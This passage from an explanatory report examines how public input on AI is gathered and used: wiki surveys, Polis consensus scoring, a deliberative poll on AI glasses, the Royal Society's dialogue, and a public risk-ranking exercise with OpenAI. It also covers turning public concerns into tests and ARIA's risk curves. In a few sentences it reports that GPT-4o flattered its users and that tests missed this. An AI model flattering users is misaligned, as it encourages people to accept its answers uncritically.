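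The two scores can still differ in important ways. The simple formula gives each vote the same weight, while the original score gives each respondent the same weight. If one enthusiast votes for an idea 20 times and nine other people each vote against it once, the simple formula gives it 100 × 21 ÷ 31, or 68, although nine of the ten voters rejected it. The simple formula also ignores how popular the competing idea is, so an idea gains as much from beating an unpopular rival as from beating the favourite. An organiser who publishes a wiki-survey ranking should therefore say which formula produced it.

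Over about four months, 1,436 New Yorkers cast 31,893 votes and submitted 464 ideas in addition to the 25 the Mayor's Office started with. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from respondents. The top idea was to protect the city's drinking water by banning fracking (a way of drilling for oil and gas) in the area that supplies it. Officials said they would have written about protecting the watershed without mentioning fracking. But they also decided which ideas other people could vote on, and they left out 220 of the 464 as inappropriate or duplicates. The office publicised the survey at community meetings and on social media, so the respondents' ranking may not match what the city as a whole wanted.

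### How Polis looks for agreement across groups

A wiki survey's score is an average, so a large majority can push an idea to the top even if a minority hates it. Polis, an online tool, addresses this problem. Participants can agree, disagree or pass on short statements, and can add their own. They can't reply to one another directly, which makes it harder to start a quarrel or clear up a misunderstanding.

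The software treats each person's votes as a row of numbers, such as 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It finds the two combinations of statements that best separate the participants and uses them as the axes of a map, where people who voted alike appear close together. To find groups, it places a few centre points on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group and repeats until the groups stop changing. The groups depend only on the votes, not on age, income or party.

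Polis then gives each statement a score called group-informed consensus. For every group, it adds 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of votes, and divides the first figure by the second. It multiplies the results together:

group-informed consensus = product over all groups of (agreements + 1) ÷ (votes + 2)

Each fraction estimates how likely a member of that group is to agree, with the same correction for small numbers as the wiki-survey website's formula. The product is therefore roughly the chance that people picked at random, one from each group, would all agree.

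Suppose 50 people vote on two statements about the self-driving car, and the software has sorted them into a group of 40 and a group of 10:

| | Statement 1: stop at once | Statement 2: continue to the hard shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements in the group of 40 | 36 | 26 |
| Agreements in the group of 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Overall support | 38 of 50 = 76% | 33 of 50 = 66% |
| Fraction for the group of 40 | 37 ÷ 42 = 0.88 | 27 ÷ 42 = 0.64 |
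| Fraction for the group of 10 | 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25 | 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67 |
| Group-informed consensus | 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.22 | 0.64 × 0.67 = 0.43 |

Statement 1 has more support overall, but Statement 2 scores nearly twice as high because both groups mostly accept it. If the software had treated all 50 people as one group, the scores would have been 39 ÷ 52 = 0.75 and 34 ÷ 52 = 0.65, and Statement 1 would have won. The result therefore depends on how the software divides people into groups, which depends on which statements people submitted.

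The formula gives a small group as much weight as a large one, which is a value judgement. If the ten are disabled passengers who can't get out of a stationary car quickly, most people would probably want their objection to count for more than a fifth of the vote. If they all work for the same carmaker, the formula gives one company something close to a veto. Because the formula multiplies across groups, a conversation with more groups tends to produce lower scores, so an organiser shouldn't compare scores between conversations unless they have the same number of groups. A high score also doesn't make a statement important, since one as obvious as "Cars should be safe" would score very well.

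In the Taiwanese consultation, 403 people submitted 126 statements and cast 8,591 votes by the start of August 2023, according to Participedia. The average participant voted on about 21 statements, only a sixth of the total. The software placed 260 people in groups. The other 143, more than a third, had probably voted too little to be placed, and a score calculated from the groups leaves them out.

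### A deliberative poll on AI glasses

*DeliberationBench* (2026) explains that a deliberative poll aims to learn what a representative sample of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply. Neither Polis nor a wiki survey shows this. James Fishkin, a political scientist, began developing deliberative polls in the late 1980s and ran the first one in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026).

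In November 2025 Meta, which sells AI glasses, held such a poll on them with Fishkin's Lab at Stanford. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that 319 Americans took part. (A shorter announcement, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*, gives 300, plus 250 people in India.) The Americans received briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, discussed the proposals in small groups online and put questions to competing experts. They rated the proposals before and after:

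| Proposal | Support | Oppose | Don't know or no answer | p-value for the change in mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses decide for themselves when to record | 18.2% → 16.0% | 54.7% → 72.7% | 13.3% → 3.9% | below 0.001 |
| The glasses choose what to record but ask first | 41.3% → 46.0% | 29.4% → 32.9% | 14.9% → 4.4% | 0.865 |
| The glasses record only when the user tells them to | 72.5% → 85.5% | 8.5% → 3.4% | 10.0% → 1.9% | below 0.001 |
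| No rules for using the glasses in public | 35.8% → 24.3% | 47.9% → 64.5% | 8.3% → 0.4% | below 0.001 |
| Governments decide how people use them in public | 31.6% → 38.9% | 48.8% → 46.4% | 10.6% → 3.2% | 0.377 |
| Workplaces and schools decide how people use them there | 62.7% → 80.4% | 20.6% → 8.5% | 6.7% → 1.7% | below 0.001 |

(The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if opinion had not really moved. The people missing from each row put themselves in the middle.)

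Support for government rules rose by 7.3 points, but the share of people with no opinion fell by 7.4 points and the mean rating barely changed. The event seems to have helped people form an opinion on this proposal more than it changed the opinions they had. On workplaces and schools, support rose by 17.7 points. The fall in "don't know" answers can account for only 4.9 of those points, so many people who had been opposed or undecided must have become supportive.

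The share of participants who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose from 38.2 to 47.2 percent, while opposition to unregulated use and to automatic recording also grew. The Lab also found mixed changes in opinion in October 2024, when nearly 900 people in five countries discussed AI agents. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants became more likely to agree that such agents help people to be creative, but less likely to agree that AI will make people feel less lonely.

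A control group in the glasses poll answered both surveys without taking part in the event. It resembled the participants in age, sex, education and type of neighbourhood, and its initial ratings were similar to theirs on all but two of the proposals. The Lab's report doesn't give the size of this group or its answers to the second survey, so readers can't tell how much the participants' opinions would have changed without the event. For the 2024 forum, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) at least gives the size of the control group (1,033).

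### Do opinions change because of information, discussion or framing?

Goyal and colleagues compared participants with control groups in two earlier Meta forums, including a 2023 forum on generative AI with 1,529 people, to see whether people's ratings had changed order or all shifted together. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cem rate a proposal 8, 5 and 2. If every rating later drops by two points, the average has changed but Ann's is still the highest. If the ratings become 4, 6 and 3, Bob's is now higher than Ann's.

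The researchers measured this with Kendall's τ (tau). If there are no ties, τ is the share of pairs of people who stay in the same order minus the share who swap. In the first case τ is 1. In the second, two of the three pairs keep their order and one swaps, so τ is 2/3 − 1/3, or about 0.33. In the 2023 forum, τ was lower among participants than in the control group on 93 percent of the questions, so participants did more than shift their views in the same direction.

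Opinions in the control groups moved closer together even though these groups only answered the survey twice, so an organiser who finds more agreement after a discussion can't assume that the discussion caused it. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that in vTaiwan, a public consultation process in Taiwan, the spread of opinion fell by 25 percent on one statement and 5 percent on another after deliberation. The smaller drop, at least, could easily come from asking people a second time. Among participants in the two Meta forums, opinions moved closer together on some questions and further apart on others.

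These comparisons show the combined effect of briefing and discussion, because the control groups received neither. To separate the two effects, organisers need to survey participants after the briefing and before the discussion, as they did in a 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. According to figures in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), the share of people who wanted to resume construction, among those who picked a side, was 57.0 percent before any information, 59.3 percent after presentations and study materials, and 59.2 percent after three days of deliberation. The discussion hardly changed the balance between the sides, but some people may have swapped sides, and undecided people may have made up their minds in the same proportions as everyone else.

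Some of the change that polls attribute to discussion may come from people thinking on their own. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants reflected on an issue with an AI system's guidance before they met their group. On a 7-point scale, their opinions moved by an average of 0.42 points before the discussion and 0.55 during it, compared with 0.24 and 0.70 in the control condition. Guided reflection made people change their minds earlier, but not by more overall. From start to finish, opinions in the two conditions moved by nearly the same amount, 0.73 and 0.79 points, and in similar directions. The stages add up to more than the total because some people moved one way and then back.

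What people say to each other probably matters too. In a 2021 event for American students on political and climate reforms, Goyal and colleagues found that groups moved towards the positions their members had voiced, and that the link was stronger in groups whose members gave better justifications. New information did not strengthen the link in the same way. Even people who had said nothing on a topic tended to move with their group. But the event had no control group, and the briefing may have caused the change rather than the discussion, because students it had already persuaded may have spoken up for their new view.

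The glasses poll gives only weak evidence about the role of knowledge. The share of participants who could identify a correct description of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) rose from 51 to 79 percent. But the share who correctly answered a question about what kind of data language models use rose only from 12.0 to 13.4 percent, which could be due to chance. Many participants therefore formed firm views on recording and privacy without learning much about how the technology handles data. Their views may still be sound, since people can reasonably object to being filmed by a stranger without understanding language models.

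There is even less evidence on framing. The organisers of the glasses poll asked about recording twice, the second time telling participants to imagine a world ten years from now in which many people wear the glasses. After deliberation, 82.6 percent wanted the user to control recording in that world, compared with 85.5 percent in the present, so the change made little difference. But the same people answered both versions and may have wanted to be consistent. The AI Policy Institute's poll on data centres, in which support for a ban depended on the alternative, suggests that other changes in framing could matter much more. Organisers could test this by randomly giving some groups a different briefing or set of options.

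## What have these dialogues found?

In 2016 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, asked members of the public what they thought of machine learning. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, asked a thousand people which AI risks mattered most to them, and OpenAI promised to respond. The British participants talked for hours about particular uses of the technology, so they mostly gave reasons for their views, while the Americans mostly voted online, which produced a ranking of the risks.

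### The Royal Society's dialogue on machine learning

The Society was interested in uses of machine learning that already existed or were likely within five to ten years. It hired the polling company Ipsos MORI, whose social researchers ran the work in three parts. According to Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017), interviewers first questioned 978 people at home in January and February 2016. In March, 55 people met in London and Birmingham for a Friday evening and all of the next day, and a total of 18 people in two groups held evening discussions in Oxford and Huddersfield. Later, 244 people joined an online community, where they discussed more examples and commented on the Society's draft explanations of machine learning.

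Recruiters approached people in the street for the workshops and used quotas to get a mix of ages, ethnic groups and social classes. For Oxford they wanted people who were comfortable with technology, and for Huddersfield they wanted people who relied heavily on public services, because machine learning might change those services. Three of the eight people in Huddersfield were permanently sick or disabled.

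The public and social scientists were clearly present, but it is harder to tell how much the participants talked to machine-learning researchers. The website DataEthics reports that the public was in dialogue with the Society's working group on machine learning, but Ipsos MORI's description of the method doesn't mention the working group taking part. The Society did present the results to machine-learning researchers at its *People and machines* session.

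Only 9 percent of the people interviewed had heard of "machine learning", but 89 percent had heard of at least one of eight uses of it. When interviewers asked about the technology in general, opinion was evenly divided. The benefits outweighed the risks for 29 percent, the risks outweighed the benefits for another 29 percent, and 36 percent thought they were equal. Opinions of the eight uses differed much more:

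| Use | Benefits greater | Equal | Risks greater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces on CCTV to catch criminals | 61% | 18% | 15% |
| Recognising speech and answering questions | 54% | 27% | 13% |
| Helping to diagnose patients from medical records | 40% | 23% | 30% |
| Robots that help in the home, for example with older people | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Driverless vehicles | 27% | 22% | 45% |
| Advertising based on web browsing | 24% | 40% | 28% |
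| Military robots that make their own decisions | 22% | 23% | 48% |
| Investing in the stock market | 18% | 31% | 41% |

Some of these differences may come from the wording. The facial recognition question mentioned catching criminals, which few people oppose, but not the innocent people police might stop by mistake. Respondents were also reacting quickly to a technology that most had never heard of by name.

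Opinions varied between social groups too. Thirty-six percent of men thought the benefits of machine learning outweighed the risks, compared with 22 percent of women. The figures were 40 percent in the highest social grades and 21 percent in the lowest. A panel that attracted mostly well-off men would therefore probably have been more enthusiastic than the country as a whole.

### How people judged each use

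Facilitators at the workshops presented examples from health, social care, marketing, transport, finance, crime, education and art, and gave people time to explain their views. Before weighing risks against benefits, participants usually wanted to know why someone wanted to use a machine and who would gain. They also asked whether a person could do the job just as well, whether the job needed human contact, and whether the machine would make the final decision.

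They then placed the examples on a chart, with social risk on one axis and social value on the other. Most saw medical diagnosis as valuable and fairly safe. They thought self-driving cars carried the most risk, because a mistake could kill someone. They rated machine-written poetry as the least risky and the least valuable, since people could already write poems.

Participants' favourable view of diagnosis came partly from the briefing. They read about a Stanford University program that measured 6,642 features of breast cancers and the surrounding tissue, while doctors had looked at three, and predicted patients' outcomes better. Ipsos MORI says this example was crucial in persuading many participants that machine learning could work. The people interviewed at home had not seen it, and only 40 percent of them thought the benefits of computer diagnosis outweighed the risks. They were asked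 about diagnosis from medical records rather than images of tumours, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Participants might have placed diagnosis elsewhere on the chart if they had read about a program that missed cancers.

Even the enthusiasts set the condition that a human doctor review the diagnosis, decide on the treatment and tell the patient. An engineer who measured only the program's accuracy would not learn this, because a hospital could break the condition even with a perfectly accurate program by texting patients their results.

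The survey included a small experiment on whether human oversight makes people more comfortable with automated decisions. Half the respondents imagined that a computer would invest their retirement savings. The other half imagined that it would recommend an investment and a human adviser would decide whether to approve it. In the first group, 24 percent felt comfortable and 44 percent felt "not at all comfortable." In the second, 34 percent felt comfortable and 25 percent felt "not at all comfortable." Adding the adviser helped, but 62 percent of the second group were still uncomfortable. A company can't assume that giving a person the final decision will satisfy its customers.

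Participants often drew on their own lives, and their conclusions differed. In a discussion of software that detects mental illness from speech, someone in Huddersfield pointed out that a computer might notice slurred words but couldn't smell brandy. A woman in Birmingham with a mental health condition thought a computer would have diagnosed her faster, because she had seen three or four psychologists before getting a diagnosis.

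Views on robots in social care also depended on whether people compared the robot with a kind nurse or with no care at all. Many participants disliked the idea of robots looking after old or disabled people, since care depends on an emotional relationship. But one person in Birmingham, who was struggling to cope and getting no help, said they would welcome a robot. Anyone writing a specification for such a robot would need to know which comparison applied.

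### What the British participants worried about

Ipsos MORI sorted the worries into four groups: that machine learning could harm people, replace them, depersonalise their lives or restrict them.

Participants' worries about harm were mainly about accidents. They wanted developers to test driverless cars on ice, in heavy rain and with objects suddenly appearing in the road. One person in London asked how a car could learn to handle an accident without first having one. Others said that any system that learns must make mistakes along the way, which worried the more cautious participants.

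Participants worried about losing both jobs and skills to machines. They expected machines to take over professional work as well as factory work, and one Londoner thought a machine could do most of what they did. They also complained that smartphones had already made people forget phone numbers and how to read a map. Participants feared that people who came to accept the first answer a computer gave them would lose the ability to weigh information for themselves, which would be especially harmful when the computer failed.

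The other two worries were closer to everyday life. Some people feared losing activities they valued, such as driving or writing poetry, or losing contact with doctors, teachers and carers. Others feared that a machine would put them in the wrong category and limit what they could do. Someone in Oxford said that being labelled as depressed by a machine could affect a person's career and even their driving licence. Several participants worried about companies passing on data. One imagined a smart fridge reporting how much alcohol its owner kept, so that a hospital refused her a liver transplant.

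People also wanted to know what would happen after a mistake. The Oxford group said that if a computer refused someone a mortgage, the lender should tell the applicant which criterion they had failed to meet, so that they would know what to change. A participant in Birmingham noticed that a single software fault could lead to many people being refused, and that nobody would discover the fault if nobody could follow how the program reached its decisions. Such a fault could affect more people than a careless bank clerk, who affects only the customers he or she sees.

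Participants found it much harder to discuss ethics and regulation in general, because they thought the right answer depended on the use. They agreed that someone should oversee the technology and tended to prefer a regulator that the government paid for but did not control. In the survey, 37 percent wanted the government to regulate private development without funding it, 34 percent wanted it to fund research, and 12 percent wanted private companies to develop the technology with no rules. The other 8 percent wanted the government to act against the development of machine learning, for instance by discouraging research.

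The online community showed how hard it can be to measure one judgement at a time. When organisers asked how useful each technology was, people often explained a low rating by citing the technology's risks. Many also made their support conditional, and a rating out of ten would record the support without the condition. For example, they would accept a computer's help with diagnosing cancer if it improved their chance of survival, or a fraud detector if someone checked the payments it flagged.

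### What the Society told researchers and policymakers

In its session for machine-learning researchers, the Royal Society stressed the public's questions about why and for what purpose people use machine learning, and who benefits or loses. Most of these questions concern problem formulation, so researchers cannot answer them by making models more accurate.

The Society's policy advice was likewise to govern particular areas of application, such as transport, rather than machine learning as such, according to a summary of a November 2017 meeting by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2017). Slides the Foundation published from the same day list the public's questions, whose answers depend on the context: who is in control, what the unanticipated consequences might be, and whom or what to trust. The Society also called for a public debate about what people want machine learning to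 do and how to share the benefits, according to the Centre for Human Genetics' *Machine learning requires careful stewardship says Royal Society*.

The participants had spent most of their time on separate examples, which made them likely to find the differences between uses important. But the survey independently supports that conclusion, since respondents viewed the best-rated use far more favourably than the worst. Familiarity with the technology did not seem to remove the disagreements. According to the Foundation's summary, young people typically understood machine learning intuitively but had the same range of reactions as everyone else.

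Governing each use separately works well for a program that reads mammograms, but less well for a chatbot, because the company that releases it can't know in advance what everyone will do with it. One person may use it to write a poem and another to ask about symptoms of depression.

### The exercise with OpenAI

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the American public which risks of large language models they cared about, so that researchers could build tests for those risks. The project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes OpenAI as the exercise's "committed audience", meaning that the company agreed in advance to consider the results and respond. The organisers told the people they recruited that the process would inform decisions at leading AI companies.

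Over two weeks, 1,000 Americans took part in a wiki survey on the website All Our Ideas. The sample matched the adult population by age, sex, income and region. Participants completed a sentence that began "When it comes to making AI safe for the public" by choosing between pairs of endings, and they could also write their own. The organisers supplied 92 endings about what kinds of harm might occur, who might suffer them, and how to measure and reduce them. Participants added another 44.

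These are the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring endings, in shortened form. As in other wiki surveys, an ending's score is roughly the percentage of contests it won.

| What the participant wants to make sure of | Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand AI and don't rely too much on something they don't understand | 67 |
| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
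| Controls check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and block harmful answers | 64 |
| People use AI to help others and not to hurt them | 64 |
| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are open about how it works | 63 |
| … | … |
| People don't become too attached to chatbots as friends or partners | 37 |
| The model just repeats what its user will agree with | 37 |
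| Governments regulate AI like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| AI models are as free to speak as people are | 33 |
| Developers drop the rules and disclaimers and let AI run wild | 20 |

Participants wrote all of the top five endings. If it made no difference who wrote an ending, the chance of that would be about 1 in 330. Participants may have been better than the organisers at expressing what other people were thinking. Another possible explanation is that endings added later usually collect fewer votes, so luck can push their scores further up or down. The ending at the bottom of the table also looks like a participant's work, which would fit this second explanation. Either way, a conventional poll would have offered only the organisers' 92 endings and left out the five that did best.

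The organisers also removed some submissions before anyone could vote on them. They had decided in advance to exclude duplicates, nonsense, insults, irrelevant remarks and anything they "could not action on", such as a statement that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". This was a reasonable way to keep the exercise on its subject, since the organisers wanted ideas for tests, but it meant that participants could vote on leaving AI unchecked and not on stopping it. In the British survey, people could at least ask the government to discourage research.

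The Collective Intelligence Project concluded that people want regulation and reject a "Wild West". The bottom score of 20 supports the conclusion about the "Wild West", but participants also gave a very low score to regulating AI like nuclear weapons. They seem to have wanted rules, though not the strictest ones on offer.

### Did people care more about governance than about particular risks?

The organisers sorted the endings into 15 categories and compared average scores. The top three were oversight, understanding and governance, which all concern how people deal with risks. Misuse came fourth and was the highest category about a particular kind of harm. It was followed by poor performance and untruthfulness, advanced AI (such as systems that take over), and the structure of the industry, including monopolies and arms races. The Collective Intelligence Project inferred that people were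 more concerned about good governance than about any specific risk.

Regulation could also rank first because it is a common second choice. Suppose one voter mainly fears scams, another fears weapons and a third fears losing a job. Each puts their own fear first and regulation second, because regulation might help with all three. When the survey pairs regulation with any one of these fears, regulation wins by two votes to one. It comes top overall, although none of the three voters cares about it most.

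Perhaps these three people should still ask for regulation together, so the ranking is useful to a government looking for a policy with wide support. It is less useful to a researcher choosing which test to build first. The organisers could have run a separate survey of only specific risks to find out which dangers worried people most.

Another weakness of the category averages is that they depend on which endings people happened to write, and one badly worded ending can pull down a small category's average. Governance contained 32 endings, while oversight and understanding had five each. The category sizes add up to 166, more than the 136 endings in the survey, so the organisers must have counted some endings more than once.

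The evidence that people worried about overreliance is also ambiguous. The winning ending made two points, that people should understand AI and that relying on something they don't understand is dangerous. Someone who only wanted companies to explain their products could have voted for it. The category on understanding came second, while "cognitive impact", which covers the loss of abilities such as critical thinking, came twelfth. The cognitive impact category contained only three endings, so its rank is uncertain. The votes are therefore better evidence that people wanted to understand AI than that they feared losing their skills.

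### The roundtable and OpenAI's reply

The fear of losing skills came up much more clearly in conversation. Six participants joined representatives of OpenAI for a roundtable, the only part of the exercise in which members of the public and an AI company could question each other. The organisers contacted the first few people who had said they were interested and spoke to them for 15 to 30 minutes to check that they were serious, so these six were probably more interested in the subject than most of the thousand.

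One of them used ChatGPT every day and worried about losing the ability to think critically. She compared it with satellite navigation, which has stopped many people from memorising routes, and said "I see myself falling into that same trap". Another feared that AI systems would eventually make better decisions than people, that governments would rely on these systems, and that people would lose control over their lives even if the decisions were good.

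The British participants had made the same comparison with maps in 2016, which suggests that the worry wasn't just a reaction to news coverage of chatbots in early 2023. But both groups may have been repeating a familiar complaint about phones.

The conversation also corrected one participant's belief that he could teach a chatbot new traits by talking to it. He learned that conversations with users generally don't change such systems, and wished that companies had put this information somewhere he could find it. A wiki survey would have recorded his votes without revealing the misunderstanding behind them.

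The organisers used what they heard to define overreliance as people taking less part in decisions, accepting a model's answers uncritically or neglecting other sources of information. They recommended that researchers build tests for it and study whether people lose skills over a longer period. They also asked companies to monitor their systems after release, show that they enforce their acceptable-use rules and share data on what people use them for. Companies were also asked to explain the technology in plain language and set up lasting ways for the public to contribute.

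In its written reply, OpenAI agreed that there was "a need for more thorough evaluation and clearer articulation of the overreliance issue", and said it had discussed the risk in the document it published with its GPT-4 model. The exercise therefore added evidence that the public thought a risk OpenAI already knew about deserved more attention. OpenAI also listed work it was already doing, including a network of outside testers and grants to ten teams studying public input into AI. It did not name a particular test for overreliance or give a date for one.

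Eighteen months after the report came out, OpenAI's tests reportedly missed GPT-4o's tendency to flatter its users. Flattery encourages people to accept a model's answers uncritically, which is part of what the Collective Intelligence Project had wanted researchers to measure.

### A recurring wish for human control

The Stanford and Meta poll of November 2025 is a useful comparison because it used a third format and covered a newer product, AI glasses. After deliberation, large majorities wanted the user to control recording and opposed leaving that decision to the glasses. Participants in the British workshops had insisted that a doctor make the final decision, and oversight had been the highest category in the 2023 exercise.

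This is the most consistent finding across the three. It appeared in two countries over nine years, among people who talked in a room, people who voted online, and people who both took a survey and joined a video discussion. It also held across very different levels of knowledge, since hardly anyone in Britain in 2016 had heard of machine learning.

Participants did not agree on what human control should involve. A patient who wants a doctor to deliver a diagnosis wants sympathy as well as a second opinion. Someone who wants smart glasses to wait for an instruction is protecting their own privacy or that of people nearby. In London, one participant wanted a human involved because "you need someone to blame when it goes wrong". A company could meet that participant's demand by making an employee sign off every decision, even if the employee never had time to read them, but this would give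 the patient neither sympathy nor a second opinion.

### What the public added to the experts' lists

Neither the British workshops nor the exercise with OpenAI clearly identified a danger that no expert had thought of. The neighbours of the East Liverpool incinerator did better, probably because they were considering a single plant and knew where it stood and how the lorries would reach it. Participants in the British workshops and the OpenAI exercise mostly discussed technologies in general, and many of the British examples were not yet part of daily life. People who have lived with a particular AI system for a few months would probably have more to add.

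The public, however, weighed some known risks differently from experts. Experts in the 2026 Delphi study, for example, ranked overreliance near the bottom for severity. A gradual loss of skill could matter a great deal to people and still score low on the study's scale, which covered only five years and set its levels partly by deaths and financial losses.

Participants also added details that a short name for a risk leaves out. An expert might list "lack of transparency", whereas the Oxford group said that a person refused a mortgage should learn which criterion they had failed, a request that a lender can act on much more easily.

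The American public's priorities among specific dangers were closer to the experts' than the surveys of general attitudes might suggest, though the categories don't match exactly. In 2023, the public's four highest categories of specific harm were misuse, untruthfulness, advanced AI and the structure of the industry. The Delphi panel's five most severe risks included weapons and cyberattacks, false information, dangerous capabilities, and competition between developers.

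### What the participants missed

The British participants mostly regarded algorithms as neutral tools, and assumed that people would stop using any that didn't work. Some hoped that computers would remove human prejudice. The participants did worry about stereotyping, particularly in policing, but they expected unfairness to come from crude or inaccurate predictions. The hospital software that favoured white patients was unfair even though it predicted costs accurately. A social scientist who studied health care could have brought such a case to the workshops.

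They also said little about people deliberately using machine learning to commit crimes, which was not among their four main worries. In the American exercise, misuse was the leading specific concern. This difference may be due more to the materials than to the participants. The eight areas in the British workshops all involved legitimate uses, such as health and education, while the American organisers included endings about harmful uses.

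Most participants thought machine-generated art could do no harm, which is the clearest example of a judgement that now looks wrong. By 2023 the British public ranked the use of data without consent among the top three harms of AI, and many wanted companies to ask creators before training on their work. A few people at the workshops who cared deeply about the arts had foreseen part of the problem. They feared that machines would produce so many poems and paintings that art would lose its cultural value. Ipsos MORI recorded their objection, but the chart left it out because it showed only where participants had typically placed each use.

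In the American exercise, the low score for emotional attachment to chatbots may be a similar mistake, though the evidence so far is weaker. In June 2023 few people had used chatbots long enough to become attached to them. The low score for flattery is harder to interpret, because the ending as printed asked for a model that *does* just repeat what its user will agree with. Its writer had probably left out the word "not". Participants who voted against it may have been objecting to flattery, in which case the survey recorded a warning about the GPT-4o problem as one of the public's lowest priorities.

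## Can the results be turned into specifications and tests?

The Collective Intelligence Project asked researchers to build tests for overreliance on AI. To build one, someone has to turn the public's concern into a defined harm, choose an indicator of that harm, set a threshold and design the test. An engineer can check the result, but each step leaves out part of what worried the public.

### From a concern to a test

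At the 2023 roundtable, a woman who used ChatGPT every day said she was afraid of losing the ability to think critically. Suppose an engineer turns her concern into a test like this:

| Step | What the engineer writes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A chatbot's mistake makes someone give up a correct answer | Skills that people lose slowly through lack of practice |
| Indicator | Of the people who first answer a question correctly, the share who switch when the chatbot gives a wrong answer | Questions with no agreed answer, such as whether to change jobs |
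| Threshold | No more than 5 percent may switch | How much a mistake matters, since a wrong date counts the same as a wrong drug dose |
| Test | 400 volunteers who have answered a quiz question correctly see the chatbot's wrong answer and then answer again | Behaviour at home, where people are tired and nobody is watching |

The first step leaves out most of what the woman feared. She was worried about what years of using a chatbot might do to her, but the test measures what people do in an afternoon. It even misses anyone who has already lost the skill, because they would get the first answer wrong and not be counted. A study lasting several years would come closer to her concern, but companies usually replace their models sooner than that. An easier check is to show the finished test to the people who raised the concern and ask whether a chatbot that passed it would still worry them.

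The engineer also has no technical reason to choose 5 percent rather than 2 or 10. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that filters job applications. The people it affects might accept it only if its bias is low enough, so they need to agree on what to measure and where to set the limit before anyone builds it. The median is a good way to settle disagreements about a limit. If five people want limits of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 30 percent, the median is 5 and the mean is 9.8. If the person who wants 30 says 100 to pull the result upwards, the mean rises to 23.8 but the median stays at 5.

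Setting several limits at once is harder, and Bachmann and colleagues know of no earlier work on choosing the measures and the limits together. The disease-screening tool from the earlier example shows how voting on each requirement separately can go wrong. Its developers couldn't give both groups the same detection rate, the same reliability of flags and the same false-alarm rate all at once. Suppose three people understand this, and each asks for a different pair of these requirements. Each requirement then gets two votes out of three, so all three pass, and the result is impossible to meet even though each person's own request was possible.

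People may also disagree about whether a system has passed. If 16 of the 400 volunteers switch, the measured rate is 4 percent, but the true rate could easily be as high as 6 percent. Somebody has to decide whether the company's system passes despite that uncertainty.

### ARIA's call for proposals

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, has paid for work on these problems through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The programme, directed by David Dalrymple, set out to build the kind of guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues describe. From the beginning, its plan mentioned social choice, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences into one decision. Heitzig (2024) pointed this out to a mailing list of researchers in January 2024, in *ARIA's Programme on Safeguarded AI*, and later joined one of the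 teams that ARIA funded.

In October 2024 ARIA published a call for proposals on what it named "sociotechnical integration". The call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. ARIA wanted experts in economics, law, politics and the social sciences to work on problems such as these:

- how people with different interests can deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risk
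- how to reach a fair bargain when their goals can't be reconciled
- how to find out how much risk a society will accept
- how to make the organisations that develop such AI take outside harms and benefits into account
- how to share the economic gains and limit the damage, for example from unemployment

ARIA said it would judge the projects by how far they shaped the design and use of Safeguarded AI systems, during the programme and afterwards. A team could therefore publish excellent research and still fall short. ARIA said the results might include mathematical theories, algorithms that engineers could build into specifications, and decision procedures that a company could write into its bylaws. It also planned a £1 million second phase to evaluate the systems' effects on society.

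ARIA chose six teams, which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a page on the programme's website, lists as follows:

| Project | Led by |
|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Cullen O'Keefe, Institute for Law & AI |
| Field building for better formal models of society | Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe, Meaning Alignment Institute |
| AI-enabled governance models for organisations that develop advanced AI | Alex Petropoulos, Centre for Future Generations |
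| Privacy-preserving AI safety verification | Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe, University of Birmingham, and Yang Zhang, CISPA Helmholtz Center |
| Aggregating safety preferences for AI systems | Markus Brill, University of Warwick |
| Deliberative AI specifications and infrastructure | Aviv Ovadya, AI & Democracy Foundation |

Ovadya's and Brill's projects deal most directly with public input, Ovadya's with deliberation and Brill's with combining the preferences of people who still disagree.

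### Societal risk curves

To find out how much risk a society will accept, ARIA suggested adapting a tool from nuclear energy and aviation, the societal risk curve. It shows how often a society will tolerate accidents that kill at least a given number of people. Two choices fix a simple version of the curve. The anchor is one point on it, for example that accidents killing 10 or more people may happen once in 1,000 years. The slope says how much rarer deadlier accidents must be:

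allowed frequency of accidents killing N or more = anchor frequency × (N ÷ anchor deaths)^slope

With that anchor, two different slopes give these limits:

| Deaths | Slope of −1 | Slope of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | once in 1,000 years | once in 1,000 years |
| 100 or more | once in 10,000 years | once in 100,000 years |
| 1,000 or more | once in 100,000 years | once in 10 million years |
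| 1 million or more | once in 100 million years | once in 10 trillion years |

A slope of −1 means that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. It suits people who think one accident with 100 deaths is as bad as ten accidents with 10 deaths each. A slope of −2 means the larger accident must be a hundred times as rare, which suits people who think a single large disaster is worse, perhaps because it can destroy a whole town. Engineers can't derive the anchor or the slope from the technology, so the public would have to choose them. ARIA proposed neither, and asked for ways to elicit such curves.

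The public would also have to decide what the curve covers. If it applies to each AI system separately, and a country has 1,000 systems that just meet the limit, accidents killing 10 or more people will happen about once a year.

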